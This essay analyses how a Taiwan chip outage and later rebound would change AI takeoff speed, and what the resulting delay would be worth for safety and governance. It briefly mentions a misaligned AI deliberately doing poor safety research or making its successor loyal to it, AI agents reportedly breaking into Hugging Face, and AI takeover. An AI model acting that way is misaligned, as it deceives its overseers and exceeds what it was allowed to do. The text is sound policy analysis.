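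Hiroshima may therefore be the best comparison. *The economic dynamics of city structure* (Takeda and Yamagishi, 2024) finds that the city's internal layout recovered within five years. The paper attributes this largely to the benefits to people and businesses of being near each other, but its model also allows for the old centre not recovering. Taiwan's chip industry could similarly depend on whether companies expect one another to return. Suppliers would have a reason to rebuild in Taiwan if they expected TSMC to rebuild there, but if they expected it to move to Arizona, many would follow it or close.

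In other ways, chipmaking is more like an economy after a crisis. Each year's growth depends on fabs that companies ordered years earlier, so two years of missed investment would leave a gap long after production resumed. Post-war Japan could speed up its recovery by adopting technology that other countries had already developed. After an outage, designers would have new chips ready, but no other country would have developed manufacturing processes as advanced as TSMC's next ones.

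Partial catch-up seems most likely after a blockade that left the fabs intact and ended in a lasting settlement. Better chip designs and factory capacity switched from phones to AI chips could then recover several months or more of a two-year delay. If the fabs were destroyed, or if investors expected another blockade, the lag would probably be at least as long as the outage, and could be longer because production would stay below its old level for years after the first new chips arrived.

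## Would a rebound make AI takeoff faster?

The return of chip production would almost certainly speed up AI progress from its pace during the outage. But takeoff probably would not be faster than it would have been without the outage, because developers would have fewer chips to run experiments and AI researchers when they reached any given level of AI capability. The main exception would be if AI took over most AI research during a long outage and the fabs then restarted at full volume.

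### Start, length and steps

The classic definition of takeoff speed is the time from AGI to superintelligence. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, finds both terms slippery and prefers to look at AI's effects on the world, for example how many years of battery or robotics progress at the old human pace AI would bring in each calendar year. But most takeoff models cover only AI research, so they use something close to the classic definition.

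An outage could change when takeoff starts, how long it lasts, and whether capability jumps suddenly along the way, and any of these could change without the others. Suppose takeoff would have run from early 2030 to mid-2031 without an outage. If chips stayed scarce after an outage, it might run from 2032 to 2036. If many chips arrived just as it began, it might start in early 2032 and end by the close of that year. Takeoff starts two years late in both cases, but in the second the world has less time between the first automated researchers and superintelligence than it would have had without the outage. A sudden jump could happen in either case, such as when a lab finishes training a model much larger than its last one.

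Evidence about when takeoff will start can be weak evidence about how long it will last. Davidson treats METR's findings at Anthropic as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research soon, but only a moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating afterwards on the same chips.

### The AI Futures Model without new chips

The most detailed estimate of how a chip shortage would affect takeoff uses the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The model forecasts when AI will reach several milestones, including the Automated Coder, which fully automates coding, and superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

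One of the model's developers ran it with a scenario in which experiment and training compute permanently stopped growing on a fixed date. The other settings came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group.

| Growth of compute | Automated Coder | From there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | about 4 years |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |

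With the 2027 stop, coding takes about 12 years to automate instead of three, so progress is four times slower. The developer explained this with a simplified calculation:

1. Experiment compute has been growing about 3-fold a year and human labour about 2-fold. Without AGI, the model expects these rates to slow to 2-fold and 1.5-fold by 2030.
2. Ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold, so a year's growth in compute raises it 1.3- to 1.55-fold.
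3. A hundred times as much human labour raises research effort about 3-fold, so a year's growth in labour raises it only 1.1- to 1.2-fold.
4. Compute therefore accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort. Without it, the rate of algorithmic progress falls gradually towards 30% of what it would have been, and averages about half over the 12 years.
5. Larger training runs normally supply about half of all AI progress. Losing those too halves the overall rate again, to a quarter.

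This leaves out automation. AI coders would make up for some of the missing compute, but they would also run short of experiments sooner. In the model, extra coding labour can raise research effort at most 15-fold. The developer thought these effects might roughly cancel out.

Timing matters so much because a freeze stops compute from growing but leaves labs the chips they have. By 2029, labs would own much more hardware than in 2027, and coding would be only about 1.2 years from full automation. In that time they would miss perhaps a two- to threefold increase in compute, which would delay the Automated Coder by about a year. The missing growth keeps adding up afterwards, so reaching superintelligence from there would still take three times as long. This is probably a slight underestimate, because the model does not include AI speeding up hardware research.

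Supply never returns in these runs, so they provide no evidence about a rebound. If a two-year outage began at the start of 2027, an Automated Coder should arrive between 2030 and 2039, but the results do not narrow that range. The runs are also slightly harsher than an outage, because in an outage some production would survive and labs could outbid other users for existing chips.

### Newer forecasts and runs

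The run's starting point is out of date. It probably dates from between December 2025, when the model came out, and April 2026, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasts moved again after METR's report on Anthropic. In November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

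If they are right, an outage starting in early 2027 would resemble the older run's 2029 stop more than its 2027 stop, because it would begin at most about a year before the automation of research. It might then delay the start of takeoff by months rather than a decade, but still make the takeoff itself much longer.

Other forecasts are later. *AI Takeoff* (2026), a post by the forum user ronbodkin, adapts the same group's model but assumes that AI improves only slowly at judging whether a research result will hold up in real use. This moves the forecast date for automating nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. Opinions vary even more widely in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a round-up that includes many sceptics as well as the researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months.

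Newer runs of the model simulate deliberate slowdowns rather than a loss of chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting research on AI capabilities to 15% of each company's compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. Their example company starts with 64% of its compute in such research, so the limit would immediately cut that compute more than fourfold. If compute normally grew 2.5-fold a year, an outage that froze a lab's stock would take about 1.6 years to leave the lab that far behind where it would have been. After that, the outage would restrict research more than the limit would, because total compute would keep growing under the limit.

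Delaying the use of new models matters more in these runs than delaying their training. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, finds that postponing a pretraining run by six weeks while research continues delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get a similar result for superintelligence. These findings suggest that takeoff would not change much if restored chip supplies allowed one large training run to start a few weeks earlier. A lasting increase in the number of experiments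 and AI researchers could matter far more.

### A simulated invasion of Taiwan

The 2025 forum post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* is a rare attempt to simulate a Taiwan outage directly. It uses two fictional companies from *AI 2027*, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent, and assumes that a war destroys Taiwan in either March or November 2026.

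OpenBrain's compute grows 3.4-fold a year until the invasion, which cuts the flow of new chips by a factor of 18. The US government then gives OpenBrain its rivals' chips, which makes its compute 2.5 times as large. DeepCent's compute grows fivefold a year throughout, and increases a further 2.5-fold when Chinese companies pool their chips in May 2026. DeepCent also steals an advanced American model in January 2027. In one version of the simulation, progress depends on the square root of compute, which represents research that still relies heavily on people. In the other, progress is proportional to compute, as it might be if AI did the research.

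In the square-root version, a March invasion shrinks the American lead to three months, and a November invasion shrinks it to eight. In the proportional version, a November invasion lets the American company's rival catch up in late 2028, about a year after the original scenario's most advanced systems appear. The post concludes that an invasion would leave the United States with too small a lead to slow down for safety.

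That conclusion depends heavily on treating the two sides differently. The post says both countries would have to rely on domestic chips, but the code never reduces DeepCent's growth. The code also leaves out the event that matters most for a rebound, when Taiwan's fabs or their replacements start delivering in volume. Instead, OpenBrain's supply of new chips falls once after the invasion and then grows 3.4-fold a year again, so with the rivals' share included it regains its old level in a little over a year and a half. This is optimistic for replacement factories.

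### What the new chips would do

A lab could use new chips to train larger models, test more ideas or run more AI workers. In the *GATE* model, more training compute lets AI do more kinds of work, while more compute for running AI increases how much of that work gets done.

The benefits would arrive at different times. Extra copies of an existing model can start work as soon as their chips are running. Experiments take anything from hours to months. A larger model takes months to train, and the lab cannot use it for research until training is finished.

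A sudden step is most likely to come from larger training runs. A lab that had been retraining models of about the same size for two years might train one with five times as much compute. This would roughly double the length of the tasks the model could complete, according to Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of how AI time horizons grow with compute. People might notice a sharp improvement when the model was released, but it would equal only about four months of progress at the rate since 2023.

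Experiments and AI workers would affect the pace of research itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>.

Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand its research compute as AI made its staff more productive. Accounting for that incentive reduces AI's share of the company's recent acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. If Tadepalli is right, losing the supply of new chips would slow AI research, and regaining it would speed research up again.

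The table below illustrates how much added chips alone would speed up research by the end of a year. The middle column applies Greenblatt's formula with labour held constant. The last column uses the earlier estimate that a lab run entirely by AI would slow down 3.5-fold with a fifth of its compute, and assumes the same relationship holds when compute grows.

| Growth in compute over one year | People lead the research | AI does all the research |
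|---|---|---|
| World, normal year (2.5×) | 1.5× | 2.0× |
| World, first year after a 2-year outage (2.4×) | 1.5× | 2.0× |
| Large lab, normal year (4×) | 1.9× | 2.9× |
| Large lab, first year after a 2-year outage (5.2×) | 2.1× | 3.6× |
| Large lab, first year after a 4-year outage (7.7×) | 2.5× | 4.9× |

The post-outage figures assume that the fabs restart at full volume, and that the large lab owns 10% of the world's chips at that point and buys 30% of the new ones. Automation makes a bigger difference than the outage in most of these comparisons. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) makes the related point that the American lead over China in computing power increasingly becomes an advantage in speed and manpower as AI improves.

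### If chips return before AI can automate research

At this stage, new chips would mainly allow more experiments and larger models, while people would still choose what to try. The new chips would make takeoff start sooner than if the outage had continued. It might even start during the first years of restored production, because labs could then train the models they needed.

But they would begin it with less hardware than they would have had without an outage, which should slow the passage. A forum post, *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, shows why they would have less. It treats capability as the sum of the logarithms of investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, and assumes that takeoff begins when this sum reaches a fixed threshold. A developer with more of one input therefore needs less of the others to reach it.

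In the post's model, when investment before takeoff uses up its room for growth three times as fast, the maximum speed of takeoff rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. Labs then reach the threshold with more computing power and less refined software, so they can run more AI researchers, who have more easy improvements left to find. According to the post, the numbers illustrate the direction of the effect and are not predictions, and the model leaves out many other effects.

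The post uses this result to argue against pausing software research. For a Taiwan outage, the same model suggests a slower takeoff. Researchers would keep improving software while hardware hardly changed, so labs would reach the threshold with fewer chips and many of the easy improvements already made. Unspent money and unused chip designs would also let labs grow, but more slowly than better software would.

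A reader of the post objected that the room for investment is not fixed, because spending on AI chips keeps growing and a lab can take a larger share of a larger supply. An outage would stop that growth too, making a fast takeoff from a low starting point even less likely.

### If chips return during the transition

Once AI does a large part of the research, a lab can use new chips to run more AI researchers as well as more experiments, and it can move chips between the two. A lab with more ideas than it can test can use nearly all of the new chips for experiments, while a lab with too few good ideas can run more AI researchers or let them think for longer.

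An outage lengthens takeoff, which makes chip supply more likely to return during it. In the older AI Futures run, if compute growth stops at the start of 2029, automated coding arrives in March 2031 and superintelligence about four years later. If chip supply returned after three years, at the start of 2032, takeoff would have been under way for about ten months.

Suppose for illustration that progress through those four years is even, so that a fifth of the passage is complete when the chips return. If the usual pace then resumed at once, the remaining four-fifths would take about 1.1 years. The whole passage would last 1.9 years, compared with 1.33 without an outage and four if the chips never returned. It could be shorter than 1.33 years only if labs covered the remaining distance about twice as fast as they would have without an outage. They would have to do this with a much smaller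 stock of chips, although their algorithms would have had longer to improve.

Restoration could still feel like a sudden acceleration to people living through it, because progress would go from about a third of its normal speed to close to normal, perhaps within a year.

### If a software-only intelligence explosion has already begun

New chips would make little direct difference to an intelligence explosion that was already fast. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson described a scenario in which AI makes software progress ten times as fast as it was then, so that training algorithms become 10,000 times as efficient in one year. Restored fabs might increase the world's compute 2.4-fold in the same time, a gain of 0.4 orders of magnitude, compared with four from software. A very fast explosion could also end before the fabs finished restarting.

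Chips would matter much more if the software intelligence explosion had stalled. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) discusses two possible obstacles. Researchers may need fast-growing compute to find better algorithms, and progress may have to wait while labs train new systems. More chips would help with both. In an example from Davidson's talk, a lab cuts a three-month training run to one month by accepting a model with a third of the effective compute. With three times as many chips, the lab could finish in one month without that loss.

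Restoring chip production would also let AI improve hardware again. During an outage, AI systems could design better chips but would have nowhere to make them in volume. Afterwards, better chips could run more AI researchers, which could design still better chips. This loop would be slower than a software-only one because each round includes months of manufacturing. For the same reason, Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) describes a software-only intelligence explosion as faster and harder to govern than one that needs new chips and factories.

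### How restoration could cause a dangerous acceleration

In one scenario, a political dispute keeps Taiwan's undamaged fabs closed for four years. Meanwhile, AI systems take over nearly all AI research. Progress is slow because these systems can run few experiments, and it falls just short of becoming self-sustaining. Labs have money, new chip designs and large, partly empty data centres.

Then the embargo ends and the fabs restart at full volume. One lab buys enough chips to expand its compute 7.7-fold in a year, which by the estimate above would make its research almost five times as fast. It doesn't need to hire anyone, because the new chips run additional AI researchers that already know everything the existing ones do. Algorithms have also improved since before the outage, so each chip can run more AI researchers than it could then. Faster research produces better algorithms, which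 make every chip more productive, including those still arriving. The extra compute could be enough to make a stalled intelligence explosion self-sustaining.

Labs might also have several unused methods that help only in larger training runs. If so, the first such run after chip supply recovers could bring an unusually large gain in AI capabilities.

That step is the weakest part of the scenario, because leading labs would already be training at very large scale when the outage began. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for the scale of training to change much. If so, most of the progress they report would have occurred even at a fixed scale, and they would benefit from it during the outage.

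The feedback between chips and AI researchers is harder to dismiss because it requires no overhang of stored hardware, only a quick rise in supply while compute is the main constraint on research. However, without an outage, the same feedback would have operated earlier and with more chips. The scenario is therefore a strong reason to expect acceleration when supply returns, but a weaker reason to expect a faster takeoff than there would have been without the outage.

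### Why the return could be gradual

If the fabs took several years to recover, takeoff would speed up only a little at a time. The earlier example of a five-year recovery had 1.4-fold growth in the world's chips. By the table's calculation, that growth would make research 1.2 times as fast if people led it and 1.3 times as fast if AI did all of it. Labs and governments could also see the chips coming months ahead.

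*GATE* models a general form of this constraint with adjustment costs, which make it expensive to expand computing capacity quickly. Investment therefore spreads out over time, even when the eventual returns are very high.

Research would also have to compete with customers for the new chips. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. After years of shortage, many companies would pay high prices for AI services, and labs with debts from the outage would need the revenue. This competition for chips would slow takeoff less if a lab thought it was close to superintelligence, because it might then expect to gain more from research than from sales.

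The dangerous scenario requires automated research, a long outage and fabs that can restart quickly, all at the same time. Automated research has looked much closer since METR's report, but few outages would last several years and still leave the industry ready to restart.

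## How much would the extra time be worth for AI safety?

The time gained from an outage would probably help AI safety on balance, even if a rebound later shortened takeoff by a few months. It would help less than a planned pause of the same length, because safety researchers would be short of chips too, and developers would not have to meet any safety standard before chips came back. The outage could do net harm if a rebound cut many months from takeoff, when AI itself might be speeding up safety research.

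This is a judgement about time alone. A war or disaster in Taiwan would be terrible whatever it did to the pace of AI.

### Does a rebound make delay harmful, or just less helpful?

People who use overhangs as an argument against pausing AI often leave it unclear what they are claiming, according to *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a forum post written in August 2023. It separates four claims:

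1. A pause does net harm, because of the overhang it causes.
2. A pause helps, but less than one might naively expect.
3. Campaigning for a pause would be bad publicity.
4. The campaigners' effort would do more good elsewhere.

The last two claims don't apply to an outage that nobody chose. The difference between the first two matters a great deal. If a two-year outage delayed dangerous AI by only 14 months, the second would be true, but the world would still have gained 14 months.

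According to the post, the first claim usually depends on two premises. One is that most progress in alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) comes from studying models that are close to superhuman. The other is that AI rebounds so fast after a pause that, at each level of capability, researchers have made less progress on alignment than they would have without the pause.

*AI pause will likely backfire* argues on similar grounds that a pause would do net harm. It attributes almost all of the risk of catastrophic misalignment to fast takeoffs. If capability jumps suddenly, developers have much less time to see what an AI is doing, work out how to improve it, and intervene. A pause that made sudden jumps more likely would increase the danger.

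*Against "argument from overhang risk"* illustrates this reasoning with two paths from 0 to 10 points of capability. On one, AI gains a point at each step. On the other, it stays at 0 until step 9 and then gains all 10 at once, so nobody has time to study the systems in between. The post calls the argument "not crazy" but lists three assumptions behind it: people know that the danger starts at 10 points and not at 7 or 2, all 10 points arrive at once, and lessons from harmless models carry over to dangerous ones.

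The post mainly disputes the second of these assumptions. Investment in chips, research and infrastructure would fall during a pause, and much of the missed work has to happen in sequence, so developers might need nearly as long to work through an overhang as they would have needed without the pause. Safety researchers lose time only if developers use up the overhang faster than takeoff would have run without a pause. People who make the argument often expect takeoff to last only a couple of years, so for their argument to hold, the catch-up would have to take months, or perhaps a year.

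The post concedes that a sharp spike would be less surprising if a pause held back a single input, such as hardware production, while everything else continued at the same speed. A Taiwan outage would come fairly close to that, since demand for AI would stay high and researchers would keep working. But fabs can only produce the missing chips month by month. The picture of capability stuck at 0 doesn't fit an outage either, because developers would keep improving their models on existing hardware and safety researchers would have those models to study.

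The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* rejects the overhang argument for different reasons. It says that even an AI that needed a large share of the world's computers might be able to invent better algorithms and chips, and thousands of faster AIs could soon be running. Keeping all hardware in use would therefore not guarantee gradual change. The supplement also says that alignment needs serial effort, in which each step depends on the one before, and that building more AIs sooner does not provide this. If this is right, two extra years would be valuable even if the models available for study hardly improved.

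Sam Altman, who in 2023 gave the overhang as a reason to reach AGI soon, has also become more open to delay. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Early months and late months

*How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) argues that extra time is worth most late in takeoff, because going too fast is riskier then and AI systems are capable enough to help with alignment and governance. It criticises one of its own proposals, a fixed limit on the share of compute that can go to AI research, because most of the time gained would come while AI was still relatively weak.

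AI may already make research at the leading labs about twice as fast. If it made safety research ten times as fast late in takeoff, a month of work then would produce as much as five months do now. That holds only for work that AI can do well and people can check. A misaligned AI might do poor safety research on purpose, or try to make its successor loyal to it. People might then need most of the extra time to find out whether they could trust the results.

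Extra time early on is better suited to work that more AI labour can't speed up much, such as some theory that has to be developed step by step. Legislatures also need time to pass laws, and auditors need practice before they can judge a developer under pressure. Security improves slowly too. AI Futures Project notes that American AI companies are far from being able to keep out a hostile state, so racing ahead might give China the same advanced models soon afterwards. If companies spent longer at lower capability levels, any models stolen while defences improved would be less capable.

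Waiting for the most valuable moment is also risky, because people may miss it. AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees that it has automated coding. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake only near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find the brakes work less well than expected.

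How much the extra time is worth depends on how hard alignment is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in an essay quoted by Gould and Bostock that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. If Lifland is right, a two-year outage would be too short to solve the technical problem, and its main value would be the chance to arrange a longer delay.

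Safe superintelligence might prevent many deaths and other disasters, so delaying it has a downside. To estimate its size, Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, puts the average person's risk of death at 0.75% a year and the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, delay would be worthwhile if each year of it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The value of delay therefore depends on how fast the risk falls rather than how high it starts, and even a 99% risk would give no reason to wait if it never fell.

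Carlsmith thinks delay would easily meet this standard for at least a few years. But that estimate is for an ideal slowdown. In an outage caused by war, safety work would probably go more slowly and other dangers would be greater.

### A break-even example

Suppose, as an illustration, that an outage delays the start of takeoff by 24 months, but the rebound then shortens takeoff from 16 months to 12. The world gains 24 early months and loses 4 late ones. If a late month is worth *v* early months, the net gain is

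24 − 4*v*.

The outage breaks even if a late month is worth six times as much as an early one. If a late month is worth twice as much, the net gain equals 16 early months. If it is worth ten times as much, the net loss equals 16 early months.

The answer depends heavily on how much the outage delays takeoff and how much the rebound shortens it.

| Early months gained | Late months lost | Value of a late month at which the outage breaks even |
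|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4 | 6 early months |
| 12 | 4 | 3 early months |
| 24 | 8 | 3 early months |
| 12 | 8 | 1.5 early months |

A delay of 24 months is optimistic for a two-year outage, because algorithms would keep improving in the meantime. If the delay were 12 months and a late month were worth five early ones, as guessed earlier, the outage would do net harm. But this holds only if the rebound shortens takeoff, which is unlikely. If takeoff became longer instead, the world would gain both early and late months, with no tradeoff between them.

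Early work can also make the remaining late months more productive. Suppose researchers used the outage to develop a reliable way of checking safety research done by AI. If this made each late month a third more productive, they would achieve as much in the 12 months left as they would have in the original 16. The outage would then do no net harm, no matter how valuable late months were.

The value of these months can also be expressed as a reduction in risk. If each early month lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, 24 of them would lower it by 2.4 points. Losing four late months would cancel this if each would have lowered the chance by 0.6 points. Nobody has measured either number, so the calculation is mainly useful for showing how much more a late month must reduce risk than an early one for the disruption to do net harm.

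### If the outage comes during takeoff

Even an outage that began soon might not fall in the early period. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects AI to automate much of AI research in 2027 and puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028. If so, an outage starting in 2027 could begin in the middle of takeoff, and nearly all the time it added would be late time.

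Suppose an outage starts four months into a 16-month takeoff, lasts 24 months, and slows progress to a third of its normal speed. During the outage, labs make eight months' worth of normal progress, leaving four months' worth to go. Even if progress then rebounded to twice its normal speed, the rest would take two more months. Takeoff would last 30 months instead of 16.

If progress slowed only to half its normal speed, labs would complete takeoff 28 months after it began, just as the chips returned, so a rebound would come too late to affect it. If AI were already improving itself quickly on fixed hardware, takeoff could end early in the outage, which would then have added very little time.

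The first case still involves a trade-off, though a smaller one. The middle of takeoff gains 16 months, but the last quarter, which could be the most dangerous part because AI is most capable then, shrinks from four months to two. The outage would do net harm only if a month in the last quarter were worth more than eight times as much as a month in the middle.

Late months in an outage would also be worth less than late months with plenty of chips. Late months are valuable largely because AI can do safety research by then, and it needs chips to run. Carlsmith points out that even if AI does most of the alignment work, it still matters how much time it has. In an outage it would have more time, but fewer copies of it would be doing the work.

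### How an outage differs from a chosen pause

The chip shortage would affect safety research in every period. Larsen and Dean's example company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and only 4% for other research, including safety. If its total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, that 4% would provide 6.25 times as much compute after two years, whereas in an outage the amount would stay about the same.

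Larsen and Dean propose moving compute away from capabilities research. In their example, this raises the share for other research to 11%, giving it 2.75 times as much compute immediately and, with fabs still working, 17 times as much after two years. A company that made the same change during an outage would get the immediate gain but not the later one. It would also be under more pressure to use its scarce chips for paying customers.

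A war could make developers less careful as well. *The Closing Window* warns that direct conflict between the United States and China would rule out even basic diplomacy on AI. Such a conflict could also increase the pressure to build more advanced systems, since either side might hope they would give it a decisive military advantage.

An example from Carlsmith shows why trust matters. Suppose a country thinks the chance of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. It has a reason to rush if it expects its rival to rush, but it may well prefer to go slowly if it expects its rival to do the same. War would make it very hard for either side to believe that the other was holding back, while an earthquake would not.

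An outage could also use up the American lead. AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind in AI capability, and would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, partly because China learns so much from American models. A company with a lead can slow down to work on safety until its rivals catch up. An outage might shrink the lead even if no company chose to slow down, because China's chip production would probably suffer less than Taiwan's. American developers would then have less room to slow down for safety later.

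In a planned pause, governments can also set conditions for starting again. Carlsmith argues against treating restraint as one long pause after which the race resumes, and prefers safety standards that developers have to meet at each new level of capability. An outage would be the kind of pause Carlsmith argues against, because fabs would reopen when engineers had repaired them or a blockade had ended, whether or not anyone had made AI safer.

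Nobody would know in advance when the chip supply would recover. A safety team that expected chips back in six months would look for quick improvements to existing models, while one that expected to wait five years could start on basic theory. A team that guessed wrong would waste much of the time. Political pauses can also end unexpectedly, but a government can extend one if the work isn't finished.

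An outage does have some advantages over a pause. It needs no treaty, and developers can't evade it by secretly stockpiling new chips, because the chips wouldn't exist. It also leaves less of the unused hardware that AI Futures Project calls "dry tinder", which could cause a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

A recent decision by Anthropic gives a sense of scale. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei calls this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026,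 *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Lifland expects this to postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, only about 5–7% of the six weeks, because Anthropic's other research continues with the models and chips it already has.

An outage would slow that other research too. In the older AI Futures run, the 2029 stop delayed the automation of coding by about a year, well over a hundred times the effect of Anthropic's decision. A temporary outage would probably cause a shorter delay than that permanent stop, but still a far longer one than a postponed training run.

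However, Anthropic may get more safety from each day of its delay than a lab would from each day of an outage. It wants to use the time to improve its models' alignment and the security of their weights, the files that contain a trained model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance AI capabilities to alignment and related projects. In an outage, a lab's most profitable response would be to have such staff make its software more efficient. Some of them might work on safety, but a chip shortage wouldn't require it.

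How companies use extra time was already a concern after earlier, temporary slowdowns. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies needed to use such time for "serious preventative controls", which still seemed to be missing.

### What governments could do before chips return

Governments would usually have some warning before large numbers of new chips arrived, and could use that time to decide what developers may do with them. They would have a lot to prepare. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of AI. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

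They could start by registering the new chips. *The Closing Window* argues that advanced chips are easier to govern because only a few factories make them, so inspectors have few places to watch. It recommends building tamper-resistant location tracking into new chips. After a two-year outage, nearly 60% of the world's AI computing power could be in new chips by the end of the first year of full production, so a rule that applied only to those chips would soon cover most of it. If many countries had built their own factories during the outage, the world would be better protected from another one, but governments would have more factories to track, which could make AI harder to control.

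AI Futures Project offers several tentative proposals that governments could adapt for the return of chip production:

- A temporary stop to improving the most advanced models, for example by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers.
- Minimum shares of compute for other purposes, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that companies publish.
- A rule that companies may only use AI models for AI research if they finished training at least nine months earlier.
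- A limit on the risk each company may create, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, judged by independent assessors.

The group prefers the risk limit if governments can make it work, but it would need the most preparation. Westover, also writing for the AI Futures Project, thinks a risk limit is the wrong approach for now because nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe. Limits on compute would be easier to prepare in time because auditors can count chips.

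Governments could tighten such limits in stages as chips arrived. If a lab's total compute grew 5.2-fold in the first year of restored production and the lab kept using 64% for capabilities research, compute for that research would also grow 5.2-fold. Regulators could hold that growth to a doubling by gradually lowering the permitted share to about 25%. With Larsen and Dean's proposed 15%, compute for capabilities research would grow only 1.2-fold. Most of the new chips would go to customers and safety work, and the lab would not have to cut its capabilities research at any point.

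Companies could instead be allowed to train models but required to wait before using them. The forum post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a minimum testing period before a company may use a new model internally for anything else. The period could start at 10 days and rise to 90. The post rejects delaying training itself, partly because algorithms would keep improving during the delay and create another overhang. A testing period would be useful after an outage because the first much larger training run might produce an unusually large jump in capability.

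### How those limits could fail

Limits on the new chips could recreate the overhang that an outage would otherwise mostly avoid. If a new government abolished the 15% limit at the end of that first year, the lab could return to using 64% of its compute for capabilities research, more than quadrupling the compute for that research almost overnight. That jump would have been impossible before restoration, because the chips did not exist. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes this outcome as a blunder, halting AI progress only to resume it later in a worse position.

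A schedule for raising the limit gradually would reduce this danger, but only if later governments kept to it. The AI Futures Project has proposed a drastic safeguard for international agreements, mutually assured compute destruction, meant to stop countries from using the accumulated chips if a deal collapses. Countries that had just spent years short of chips might find this safeguard especially hard to accept.

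Better algorithms could undermine limits on training more gradually. Suppose a law written before the outage banned training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If algorithms became 1.8 to 5.1 times as efficient over two years, developers could match a model trained at that limit with between 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 5.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Governments would have to lower the limit to that range to keep it as strict, and continue lowering it afterwards. *The Closing Window* warns that limits on compute would become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could eventually train a dangerous model.

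Governments could restrict research on more efficient algorithms, but such research is much harder to monitor than chip production. *The Closing Window* suggests keeping track of leading researchers and interviewing them regularly, which is feasible partly because few people can advance the frontier. These checks would lose much of their value once AI did the research. Under a limit on training runs, companies could still use new chips to run thousands of AI systems as researchers, so governments would need to limit that use too.
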